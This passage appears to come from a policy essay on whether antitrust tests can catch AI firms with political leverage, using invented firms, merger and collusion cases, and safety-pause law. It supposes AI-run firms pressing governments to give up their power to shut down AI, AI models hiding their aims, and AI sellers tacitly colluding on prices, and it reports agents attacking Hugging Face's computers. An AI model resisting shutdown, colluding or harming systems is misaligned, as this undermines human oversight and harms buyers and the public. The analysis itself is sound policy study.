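| Meta's acquisitions, US | 2012 to 2025 | No remedy; appeal pending | Market definition, with evidence on users |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, UK | 2019 to 2025 | Outside merger law | Whether Microsoft had control |
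| WhatsApp and AI assistants, EU | 2025 to 2026 | Interim access order | Access and entrenchment |

Each of the two American cases took about five years from the first complaint to the trial judge's final decision, and both began before ChatGPT existed. If an AI company broke the law in 2027 and the government sued at once, a case moving at the same speed would produce its first remedy in 2032. The delay before a suit can be even more harmful. The government waited about a decade to challenge Google's contracts and eight years to challenge the Instagram purchase.

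Delay helped both defendants because the judges assessed the market as it stood when they ruled. Boasberg found that Meta no longer had the monopoly it might once have had, and Mehta was more lenient with Google because new rivals had arrived. This approach is reasonable for buyers where competition has returned, but it is a poor safeguard against political leverage, which a company could acquire while dominant and keep afterwards.

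Structuralist evidence has influenced these cases more than structuralist rules have. Mehta used Google's market share and the barriers facing rivals to establish its power, and he protected rivals' chance to compete even though users were content. But he could act only after finding Google's contracts illegal, and even then he declined to break up the company. Neither American judge treated size or political influence as a reason to restrain a company. Structuralists may have better prospects in Congress. Takigawa and Radic mention reports that two senators would reintroduce the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would restrict the largest platforms without requiring proof of harm to consumers.

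## Five hypothetical AI firms judged by both tests

No court has yet judged an AI company that a government could not do without. The five invented cases below show how both tests would apply to such companies and to some others, using numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

1. The price-cutter sells AI models. Over four years its price for a given amount of work halves each year, from $16 to $1. Its market share climbs from 30 to 80 percent and its annual sales from $20 billion to $120 billion. Most banks and ministries use its models and would need three years to move to a rival.
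2. The conglomerate is an AI-run firm with 5 percent of each of sixty markets. Each market is worth $20 billion a year, so the conglomerate's sales are $60 billion. It spends $300 million a year on politics.
3. The freight firms are 200 companies with 200 different owners. Each has 0.5 percent of a country's freight market and sales of $1 billion. Copies of one AI model run all of them, and the copies share the same aims.
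4. The organ specialist sells AI software for tuning church organs. It has 95 percent of its market, sales of $5 million and no political contacts.
5. The state contractor's model runs a government's tax collection, welfare payments and military logistics. It has 20 percent of its market and sales of $12 billion, and it charges less than its five rivals, which are just as capable and have 16 percent each. The government would need 30 months to replace it.

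In these hypotheticals, every firm except the organ specialist wants the government to give up its power to shut down AI systems, which voters want it to keep. The price-cutter and the state contractor could get their way by threatening to withdraw their services, the conglomerate by spending money, and the freight firms by stopping their trucks together. Officials who had given up the power would struggle to get it back. These assumptions make four of the five cases dangerous, because the firms can turn their economic power into political leverage that is hard to reverse.

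None of the firms has merged with another or shut out a rival, so the American merger presumption would not apply to any of them. The table therefore uses a stricter concentration test, which flags any firm with more than 30 percent of a market whose Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The size test is the $30 billion cap on annual sales from the earlier example.

| Invented case | Consumer welfare standard | Concentration test | Size cap | Dangerous? | Errors |
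|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-cutter | Passes | Flags | Flags | Yes | Consumer standard misses |
| Conglomerate | Passes | Passes | Flags | Yes | Consumer standard and concentration test miss |
| Freight firms | Passes, unless someone proves an agreement | Passes | Passes | Yes | All three miss |
| Organ specialist | Passes | Flags | Passes | No | Concentration test raises a false alarm |
| State contractor | Passes | Passes | Passes | Yes | All three miss |

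The number of errors isn't a valid way to rank the tests, because each case was chosen to expose a particular weakness. A list that included fifty harmless retailers with sales above $30 billion would make the size cap look very inaccurate.

### The price-cutter

The price-cutter would pass the consumer welfare standard even if it had doubled its price each year instead of cutting it, because, as Hovenkamp points out, a firm that simply raises its own price has not restrained competition.

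Low prices start to matter if the company misbehaves, for example by signing contracts that stop banks from using rival models. Its lawyers would point out that its price had fallen by 94 percent in four years, but the court should compare that price with the one competition would have produced. AI prices fall quickly anyway, and the price-cutter has only kept pace with the OECD's index for language models. Goldstein and Salib give a steeper example from 2025, when OpenAI's price for processing a million tokens (short pieces of text) with its leading model fell from $10 to $1.25 in about eight months.

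If competition would have cut the price by 60 percent a year, the price would now be 41 cents, and the price-cutter's customers are paying more than twice that. A court could also count lost quality and innovation, such as a more reliable model that an excluded rival would have built. None of this would support a case against a price-cutter that won its customers fairly.

The concentration test gives a much earlier warning. If the company's share reaches 45 percent after one year, that share alone adds 2,025 points to the index. The size cap flags the company once its sales pass $30 billion. A consumer-welfare case could start only after misconduct, and might then take five years.

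But the early warning could easily be wrong. If banks and ministries could switch in a month, the price-cutter would have very little leverage despite its market share. Goldstein and Salib note that AI products differ in ways customers care about, which means many customers may be willing to pay for two indefinitely. An 80 percent share of spending is less worrying if most customers already use a second supplier's model alongside the first.

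Structuralists can answer that a high market share itself makes a firm harder to replace. The price-cutter's rivals together serve 20 percent of the market, so they would need five times their present capacity to take over all its customers at once, and chips and data centers take time to build.

### The conglomerate

The conglomerate adds 25 points to the index in each of its sixty markets, and its customers can all buy elsewhere, so it exceeds only the size cap.

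Hovenkamp would see little wrong with the other verdicts. He complains that the antimonopoly movement is often suspicious of large firms entering new markets, and cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's suggestion that lawmakers act in advance to keep Google, Apple and Amazon from dominating the car industry. A large newcomer usually gives buyers another choice. The conglomerate does this in sixty markets, so removing it could raise prices in all of them.

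He would also rather limit the $300 million than the $60 billion. That preference fits this case best, because money is the conglomerate's only source of leverage, but the constitutional obstacles remain.

The size cap would rightly catch the conglomerate, but for a poor reason, since it would also catch a supermarket chain with the same sales and no interest in politics. Hovenkamp notes that no Big Tech company was among the twenty biggest lobbyists for 1999 to 2017 as a whole, although Google was among the leaders in four individual years. A size cap would therefore have caught many companies that were not yet using their size for political influence.

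Defenders of the consumer welfare standard can also reply that it counts harm to buyers that a concentration index does not show. Suppose twenty conglomerates each had 5 percent of all sixty markets. The index would be only 500 in each market, but a firm that cut its price in one could expect the others to retaliate in the remaining fifty-nine, so prices might stay high everywhere. Economists call this multimarket contact. Even if it harmed buyers, the law would still require proof of an agreement.

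The conglomerate could also escape the cap by splitting into three firms, each with $20 billion in sales and a different owner, that all kept the same AI system in charge. A system that cared more about its own aims than about who received the profits would lose little from the split.

### One model, two hundred owners

Each freight firm adds a quarter of a point to the concentration index, so the market scores 50. If one company owned them all, the market would score 10,000 and the company would have $200 billion in sales. A group of firms that can stop a country's freight therefore passes every test that counts legal owners.

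Copies of one model might coordinate without any agreement because they reason alike. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in simulated markets where four AI sellers set prices for 200 rounds. The sellers could not communicate and were told only to earn as much as possible over the long run. At the price that was best for the group, each earned about 0.20 a round. A seller that undercut the others could earn 0.34 and leave them with 0.08, so each had a strong incentive to compete.

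Lee measured the result with an index that is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. The index averaged 0.79 when Claude ran all four sellers, 0.72 when Gemini did, and 0.24 when DeepSeek did. GPT's average was slightly below zero, but its customers did no better, because prices often drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

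The opening prices are especially relevant to the freight firms. Before seeing any other seller's price, every seller using Claude opened at 2.50 and every seller using Gemini at 3.00, in all 220 cases for each model. No owner arranged these matching prices. But the experiment used each provider's cheapest model with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum, and four sellers can coordinate more easily than 200.

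Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Markets with two Claude and two Gemini sellers averaged 0.92, higher than either model reached alone, while markets with one seller from each of the four providers averaged 0.02. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) likewise found that some differences between agents weakened their coordination but a difference in model size alone did not. When only size differed, the larger model kept the price high and the smaller one followed.

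This kind of coordination is called tacit collusion. Firms keep prices high by watching and anticipating one another, without agreeing to do so. This harms buyers as a cartel does, so the consumer welfare standard would count the harm. But section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and similar behavior alone does not prove one.

A recent decision shows what other evidence a court might accept. In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), guests accused Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room prices through shared AI software. They alleged that the hotels fed it private data on prices and bookings and accepted its recommended price 90 percent of the time. In 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. A casino-hotel would normally cut room prices to bring in gamblers, so charging more appeared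 to go against each hotel's own interest. An executive of the software company had also urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

In July 2026, the appeals court reinstated the lawsuit, holding that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that the hotels had agreed to fix prices. Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) calls the decision significant because several trial courts, and the only other appeals court to consider the issue, had thrown out such claims. The other appeals court was the Ninth Circuit, in a similar case called *Gibson*, which the Supreme Court declined to hear in April 2026.

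According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the two appeals courts did not really disagree. The Atlantic City guests alleged three things that were missing from *Gibson*: an agreement among competitors, an exchange of private data, and hotels that followed the software's recommendations. The freight firms clearly meet the last condition, because the copies make the decisions themselves. But if each owner chose the model independently and each copy sees only public prices, a lawsuit would probably fail. It would have a better chance if the developer had advertised the model as a way to end price wars and the owners had signed up because their rivals had.

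Prosecutors might instead argue that the freight firms are a single firm. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns cannot conspire under section 1, because one decision-maker controls both. The law professor Chris Sagers noted that by 2009 lower courts had extended this reasoning to other arrangements.

The following year, the Supreme Court showed the limits of this reasoning in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). The league's 32 teams licensed their logos through a joint company, which gave Reebok the exclusive right to make their caps. The justices unanimously held that the teams were still capable of conspiring, because each had its own owner and pursued its own profits. The test was whether an agreement joined "independent centers of decisionmaking", regardless of legal form.

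The freight firms are a hard case under that test because their separate owners and profits suggest 200 centers of decision-making, while their shared model and aims suggest one. A court might look at whether anyone can direct all the copies at once. A developer that could change every copy's behavior with an update would closely resemble the driver in *Copperweld*, but there would be no such driver if the copies merely thought alike.

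Winning this argument would help structuralists more than prosecutors. Counted as one firm, the freight firms would fail both the concentration test and the size cap. But the price-fixing claim would also fail, because a single firm cannot conspire with itself, and section 2 would still require exclusionary conduct. The *Copperweld* majority admitted that this leaves a gap in the law, since one firm can restrain trade as much as two conspirators without breaking section 1. The Court also said that a company's purchase of control over another is open to legal review, but none of the freight firms has bought control of anything, and their owners have only licensed software.

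The firms' political power is even harder to challenge under antitrust law. Competitors may lawfully lobby together, so proof that the freight firms had coordinated their lobbying would not help the case against them. An agreement to stop carrying freight would be easier to challenge because it restrains trade, but the copies might be able to stop on the same day without one.

Regulators could count models instead of owners, which would give the freight market a score of 10,000. This would be an improvement if copies reliably behaved alike, but Lee's results suggest that whether they do depends on the model. When DeepSeek ran all four sellers, half the markets ended up close to competitive prices. Owners may also give copies different instructions. Two hundred bakeries that used one model to order flour and answer the phone would get the same score as the freight firms, though nobody would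 have reason to fear them. Regulators would have to establish that the copies shared aims as well as software, which would be very difficult if the model hid its aims.

### The organ specialist

The organ specialist's market scores above 9,000 on the index, but politicians have never heard of the company. If it charges churches $10,000 a year for software that would cost $6,000 in a competitive market, it harms the churches financially without endangering the country.

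Structuralists can fairly say that neither the merger presumption nor Khan's separation rule would apply to such a company. The concentration test raises a false alarm here because it has been extended to firms that grew on their own, but the same extension allows it to catch the price-cutter.

They could add that a small monopoly is not always harmless. Suppose the company had the same sales and market share but sold the only software that can check an army's ammunition for faults. It would still pass under the size cap and the consumer welfare standard, and only the concentration test would flag it. A regulator who wants to catch the ammunition company with the concentration test must also look at the organ specialist and the many other small firms that dominate an obscure trade.

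If the organ specialist had kept rivals out with exclusive contracts, the consumer welfare standard could condemn it too. That would be the right result for protecting churches, and a false alarm only if the standard were being used to detect political danger.

### The state contractor

The government could not collect taxes without the state contractor, even though the contractor's market shows all the usual signs of healthy competition. The market scores 1,680 on the index, just below the threshold. The contractor is under the size cap and offers the lowest price.

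Structuralists could reply that the test was applied to the wrong market. Six suppliers competed for the contract, but only one can run the tax system next month. If the market is defined as running this government's systems over the next 30 months, the contractor has a 100 percent share. The Meta case showed how much a ruling can depend on the market definition. But by the same reasoning, any supplier with a long contract, even a caterer, would be a monopolist.

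Economists who use the consumer welfare standard could estimate part of the contractor's power in dollars. Suppose that changing suppliers would cost the government $3 billion and the contract has five years left. The contractor could then charge almost $600 million a year more than its rivals before the government would save money by switching. That is market power, even with five capable rivals. But the contractor seeks a change in the law instead of raising its price. That change would not appear in any measure of consumer surplus, and the contractor has not restrained anyone's trade.

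The government probably should have written a better contract, as a defender of either test might say. That is a good argument for leaving the problem to purchasing rules, but the contractor remains just as dangerous in the meantime.

### A test for dependence

Since none of the three tests measures dependence well, a regulator might try to measure it directly. Such a test would flag a supplier if replacing it would take longer than its customers could cope without it, and if the public cannot do without the service.

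If the government could manage for only one month on reserves and paper forms, the test flags the state contractor by a wide margin, because replacing it takes 30 months. The test also flags the price-cutter if banks and ministries could manage without it for only two months, since they would need three years to replace it. The organ specialist passes because people can tune organs by ear. The test would flag the ammunition company despite its tiny sales, and would pass a company with 80 percent of a market if its customers could leave in a month. In these cases it works better than market share or size.

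The test would miss the conglomerate, whose customers could replace it in a few weeks and whose leverage comes from money. It would also miss a company that slanted an AI assistant's political answers, if users could easily switch but saw no reason to.

The freight firms would escape too if the regulator examined them one at a time. A customer of any one firm has 199 substitutes, all of which would stop on the same day. Less extreme versions of this problem may be common. A ministry might keep a second supplier in reserve without knowing that both build on the same model, or that the second has too few chips to take over the work. Regulators would have to check that a substitute was independent and had spare capacity.

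The test would often raise false alarms, because it measures whether a threat would work, not whether anyone wants to make one. Every country depends on electricity and water companies that it could not replace within a month, and most of those companies have never tried to extract a law in return for service. A supplier could also fail the test because a ministry had dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work. Dependence makes more sense as a reason for officials to look closer than as an offense, because penalizing it would punish companies for being useful.

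Courts would find this evidence harder to handle than market shares, because both times are estimates that the supplier and the ministry have reasons to distort. The supplier would say that leaving was easy. The ministry might exaggerate the difficulty to get a bigger budget, or play it down to hide a bad decision. To help settle the matter, one district tax office could work for a week without the contractor's model, and another could try a rival's. The results would give a judge more useful evidence than a general claim that a company had too much political influence.

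A dependence test might also be easier to defend under the Constitution than a rule aimed at companies' political influence. A rule meant to keep tax collection, welfare payments and military supplies running would have a purpose unrelated to speech, even if it also made ministers harder to threaten.

Regulators would have to repeat the measurement, because dependence can grow while the contract, the price and every market share stay the same. In the first year, the tax office might cope for six months because it still has clerks who remember the old system. By the fifth year, most of those clerks would have retired, and the office might cope for only one month.

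## What breakups, access duties and safety agreements would do

A regulator who finds that a ministry cannot manage without one AI supplier must decide how to respond. Structuralists propose more remedies than courts usually order, and Congress could impose most of them without waiting for a company to break the law. Narechania and Sitaraman favor rules set in advance because they expect antitrust cases to come too late. Each remedy weakens some sources of political leverage but not others, and a few could cost buyers a great deal.

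### Breaking up an AI company

In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies. Each refinery and pipeline could go to only one of them. An AI company's most valuable asset is its model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The weights are a computer file, so a court could give every successor a complete copy at almost no cost, but it would still have to divide the engineers, chips and data centers among them.

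A breakup is more attractive to buyers when the AI model can be copied, because they don't have to wait for a rival to train one. In the earlier example of an improved AI service, a monopolist with a unit cost of 20 charges 100 and sells 80 units. If a court splits it into two companies with the same model, and each chooses how much to sell given what the other sells, the price falls to about 73 and buyers' surplus rises from 3,200 to about 5,690.

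A breakup could also free a government from dependence on a single company. The government in the state contractor example would need 30 months to replace its supplier. If a court split the contractor and each half had the model and the software that connects it to the tax office, the government might be able to switch from one half to the other in weeks, provided the second half had enough chips.

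Paying for the next model is a bigger problem. Suppose it costs 4,000 to train and the old one will soon be worthless. The undivided company would earn 6,400 from the new model and keep 2,400 after paying for training. If both successor companies trained a new model, each would earn only about 2,840 and lose money. One would probably drop out, and the monopoly would return. Goldstein and Salib's figures suggest that training costs less relative to the size of the market than in this example, in which case both companies could survive.

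If an AI system holds the power, giving each successor company a copy of it defeats the purpose of the breakup. Standard Oil's successors had different managers, who could come to want different things. Two successors run by copies of the same AI would start with the same decision-maker, and copies of one model can act alike without communicating, as they might in the 200 freight firms example. Both copies would have any hidden fault, and thieves would have two places to steal the weights from.

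A court could instead give the weights to one successor company and make the other train its own model, but the second company would have little to sell until it finished. Or the court could let both use the old model and require them to train their next models separately. Those models might gradually behave differently, though a judge would find it hard to tell whether they did.

### Separating cloud from models

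Narechania and Sitaraman would stop cloud companies from also selling models and applications. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. A railroad that owned a coal mine had a reason to give other mines worse service, and a cloud company with its own model has a similar reason to mistreat rival developers.

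A rule that covered partial stakes, as the Hepburn Act did, would apply to the AI partnerships that merger law mostly misses. Microsoft would have to sell its share of OpenAI or stop supplying it with computing power, and Amazon and Google would face the same choice over Anthropic. Developers would be less exposed to pressure from a supplier that competes with them, but they would lose some of their biggest investors. A ministry that relied on one developer's model would still depend on it just as much.

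Separation can raise prices if both layers lack competition. Suppose a cloud company sells the computing, a developer sells the model, and the whole unit cost of 20 is for computing. The cloud company's most profitable price is 100. The developer then adds its own markup and charges 140, so sales fall to 40 units.

| Arrangement | Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Total profit before training costs |
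|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company with cloud and model | 100 | 80 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Two successors, each with cloud and a copy of the model | 73 | 107 | 5,690 | 5,690 |
| Separate cloud and model monopolies | 140 | 40 | 800 | 4,800 |
| Separate monopolies, cloud price held at cost | 100 | 80 | 3,200 | 6,400 |

If a breakup separated cloud companies from AI developers, each could add its own markup, a problem economists call double marginalization. Competition among three large cloud companies would make it milder. Narechania and Sitaraman recognize that a separated platform could still overcharge or turn customers away, so they would combine separation with duties to serve and sometimes with price regulation.

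### Duties to serve and regulated prices

Under an equal-access rule, a company may run more than one business but must offer outsiders the same service and prices as its own divisions. Railroads and telephone companies had to publish their prices and charge them to everyone. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest similar duties for cloud providers, developers of general-purpose models and, while chips are scarce, chip companies.

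A duty to serve would directly weaken a supplier's threat to withdraw, because the supplier could no longer lawfully cut off the tax office. But the government would have to enforce the duty against a company it depends on. Fines should work on owners who care about money, but they might have little effect on an AI system with other aims. The tax office might also have stopped working by the time a court acted.

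Equal access is also harder to police than separation, as Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge, because officials have to examine how a company treats each customer. Large buyers would lose their negotiated discounts. Public prices would help sellers watch one another and keep prices high. A developer that had to serve everyone might also have to serve someone it suspected of planning a cyberattack. The rule would therefore need a safety exception, which a company could abuse to exclude a rival.

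Utility regulators often set prices that cover a company's costs plus a reasonable return on its investment. If an AI company had invested $50 billion and a regulator allowed it a 10 percent return, it would earn $5 billion a year. This might be far less than it could earn as an unregulated monopolist, and would leave it less to spend on politics. But each extra percentage point would be worth $500 million a year, so the company would have a strong reason to influence the regulator. AI costs also change so fast that a price based on last year's costs could be much too high.

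Rules that make it easier to switch providers might reduce dependence more. Telephone companies had to let customers keep their numbers when they moved to a competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common interface that would let software send requests to any company's model. They also suggest federated learning, in which many companies improve a shared model while keeping their own data. This would reduce the leading company's data advantage, but more of the industry would rely on a single model and be exposed to its faults.

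### Public alternatives and cooperatives

A public option is a government service that people can use instead of a private one. Narechania and Sitaraman propose one for cloud computing, and cite Japan's plan for a public supercomputer that AI companies can use. They warn that an American program for researchers might rent computers from the same few cloud companies and so strengthen them.

A public data center running an open-weight model would be a useful backup for a government worried about a private supplier's leverage. The model might be some months behind the best, but it could keep tax collection running if the supplier withdrew. Taxpayers would pay for computers that might often sit idle and for staff who knew how to take over. The system would also give politicians direct control of a powerful tool.

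Narechania and Sitaraman also discuss cooperatives, companies that their users own and control. In the early 19th century, American legislatures gave customers much of the voting power in some turnpike, canal and bank monopolies. An AI cooperative would return its profits to its users, so no small group of investors could spend them on politics. But the users would have to raise billions of dollars to train a model, and they could be as mistaken about its aims as any other owner.

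### Whether more rivals mean less care

Most of these remedies are meant to give customers more suppliers, but developers with more rivals may take less care. A laboratory that spends three extra months on safety tests bears all the losses from the delay, while the public gets much of the benefit. Customers may not reward that caution, because they cannot easily judge a model's safety and an accident may mostly harm other people.

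The number of developers also affects the risk of a serious accident. If each of ten laboratories has a 1 percent chance of causing one, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 10 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single laboratory. If competition makes each of the ten careless enough to double its risk, the combined chance rises to about 18 percent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He points to an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Amodei fears that within a year more capable agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can do harm nobody asked for, but weaker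 evidence that competition was the cause, since a monopolist might have made the same mistakes.

Korinek and Vipra identify a case where competition might have to give way to safety. Releasing a model for anyone to download makes entry easiest for rivals and sets the price at zero, which they say produces the most consumer surplus. But they warn that releasing highly capable models this way may at some point be unsafe.

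But they also regard measures against concentration as a "vital check" on power. A single laboratory would be freer to go slowly, but nobody could make it do so if it had enough leverage over the government, and it might still hurry to stay ahead of China. Rivals can also expose one another's mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, but a monopolist would have no competitor to do this.

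### Why antitrust law distrusts a joint slowdown

The laboratories could remain separate and agree on shared precautions. Amodei proposes that AI companies in democracies adopt common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He accepts that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.

A company can lawfully slow down alone, but doing so may achieve little if its rivals keep going. A Lawfare article by the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead quotes a leading developer as saying it expects to slow down or pause if its main competitors verifiably do the same.

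An agreement among AI developers to pause work on their models falls under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements among competitors to restrict output without considering their benefits. A pause would restrict output by keeping better models from customers, much as an oil cartel keeps oil from the market. Felstead compares four versions of a scheme from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), in which developers stop work on models that fail tests for dangerous abilities.

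| Version | How the pause happens | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers promise one another to pause after a failed test | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each developer promises the same auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | Real, but with some argument for a fuller hearing |
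| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

A court might strike down a safety pact even under the rule of reason, which allows a fuller hearing. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work on buildings and bridges.

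Justice John Paul Stevens called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell inferior products. But Congress had chosen competition, and a court applying the rule of reason could not ask whether competition itself was bad for the public. An exception for dangerous goods and services would have nearly repealed the Act. Anyone who wanted an exception for a particular industry had to ask Congress.

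The engineers' rule kept price information from every client, whether or not a project was dangerous. An agreement to pause briefly after a failed safety test would be much narrower, and developers could argue that customers will buy AI only if they trust it. A court could consider that argument because it concerns competition. If developers argued instead that rivalry makes them reckless, they would be making the same kind of argument that Stevens rejected in the engineers' case.

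The consumer welfare standard can also lead a court to condemn a delay that does more good than harm. Suppose a one-year delay of the improved AI service costs buyers 1,400 in surplus but lowers by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would do 1,000,000 worth of harm to the public. The expected benefit is 10,000, about seven times the buyers' loss. But most of it goes to people who aren't buyers in this market, so a court that looked only at buyers would condemn the delay.

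On September 18, 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged slowdown pact. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements, including favorable replies to Amodei's essay and policy chief Chris Lehane's confirmation that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

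The plaintiffs say the slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to companies slowing down individually, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Executives who praise the same essay haven't necessarily agreed to do anything. Lehane's statement is better evidence of an agreement, although companies can work together on safety without promising to slow down.

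### Felstead's proposals

Felstead thinks most other safety work, including joint testing and reports of accidents, would survive a legal challenge, but he worries that companies will avoid it because they cannot be sure it would. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise finds that existing law leaves AI companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

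One of Felstead's reforms would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under that law, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government are liable only for the harm they caused instead of the usual triple damages. The law excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would make an exception to that exclusion for pauses with a specific safety trigger, a time limit and outside review.

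An amendment that only moved pauses under the rule of reason could leave them open to challenge under *Professional Engineers*, because the Act directs courts to consider factors "affecting competition". To prevent that, Congress would need to say that a qualifying pause is lawful, or that courts must count its safety benefits.

Felstead also supports an exemption for sharing information about the risks of advanced models, modeled on a 2015 law that protects companies when they exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill to create one. The bill covers information and assistance, so it would help a laboratory warn its rivals about a dangerous fault but might not protect an agreement to stop training.

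Without Congress, the FTC and the Department of Justice could also issue new guidelines on cooperation among competitors to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines generally protected collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of a market, so the leading laboratories would need a different safe harbor. A company can already ask the Department whether it would sue over a proposed agreement. Neither new guidelines nor the Department's answer would stop private lawsuits like *Buist*.

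Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thought new guidelines were possible because Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, had opposed withdrawing the old ones. But Ferguson has since questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

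### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says that commercial competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

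The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to each word that actually comes next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, while a better predictor that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. A limit would therefore set a minimum perplexity that a laboratory could not go below until it had adequate safeguards.

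Perplexity is an incomplete measure of ability, however. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while building a far more powerful agent.

A better measure would help with safety, but it would also help the agreement restrain competition more effectively. Cartels often fail because members cheat and the others can't tell. A reliable shared measure would expose cheating, and so would Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside each company. A court would have to decide whether such verification made the public safer or mainly protected the companies from one another.

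### Restraint or a cartel of the powerful

A structuralist could welcome limits on AI because they limit private power. A less capable model gives its owner less leverage and is less dangerous if it has aims of its own. Slower progress would also give governments more time to arrange alternatives. Justice Douglas's argument against relying on the good character of steel executives seems to favor binding limits over voluntary promises.

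But the same argument counts against letting the companies write the limits. Antimonopoly writers have been among the sharpest critics of the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for it a "ruse", but also suggest how to organize safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. Amodei himself writes that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

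Whether a pact would protect the leaders depends partly on whether it caps capability or slows progress. Suppose a leader's model scores 10 on some agreed scale, a follower's scores 8, and both improve by 2 points a year. If the pact forbids scores above 12, the leader must stop after one year, and the follower catches up a year later. If the pact instead halves everyone's speed, the leader stays 2 points ahead, but that lead now amounts to two years instead of one. OpenAI's proposal is closer to the first kind of limit and Amodei's to the second, so structuralists should object more to Amodei's. Either kind could exclude newcomers if it required tests that only large companies could afford.

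A safety pact could also give its members political leverage that none of them had alone. Companies that had learned to coordinate a pause could jointly threaten to withdraw their services, and a ministry that bought from four of them would then be as dependent as if it had only one supplier. Antitrust law would normally forbid such a boycott, but a broadly worded exemption might protect it.

A legal requirement would avoid much of this, since developers would not need to negotiate with one another. It would also fit Vaheesan's view that elected representatives should make such choices openly, but Congress may be too divided to pass one. Felstead mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act as another possibility. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives the companies some protection from antitrust claims. Officials could then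 require that newcomers be able to join and that nobody discuss prices. But the companies would depend on the president's continued approval, and a president could use that dependence to demand favors unrelated to safety.
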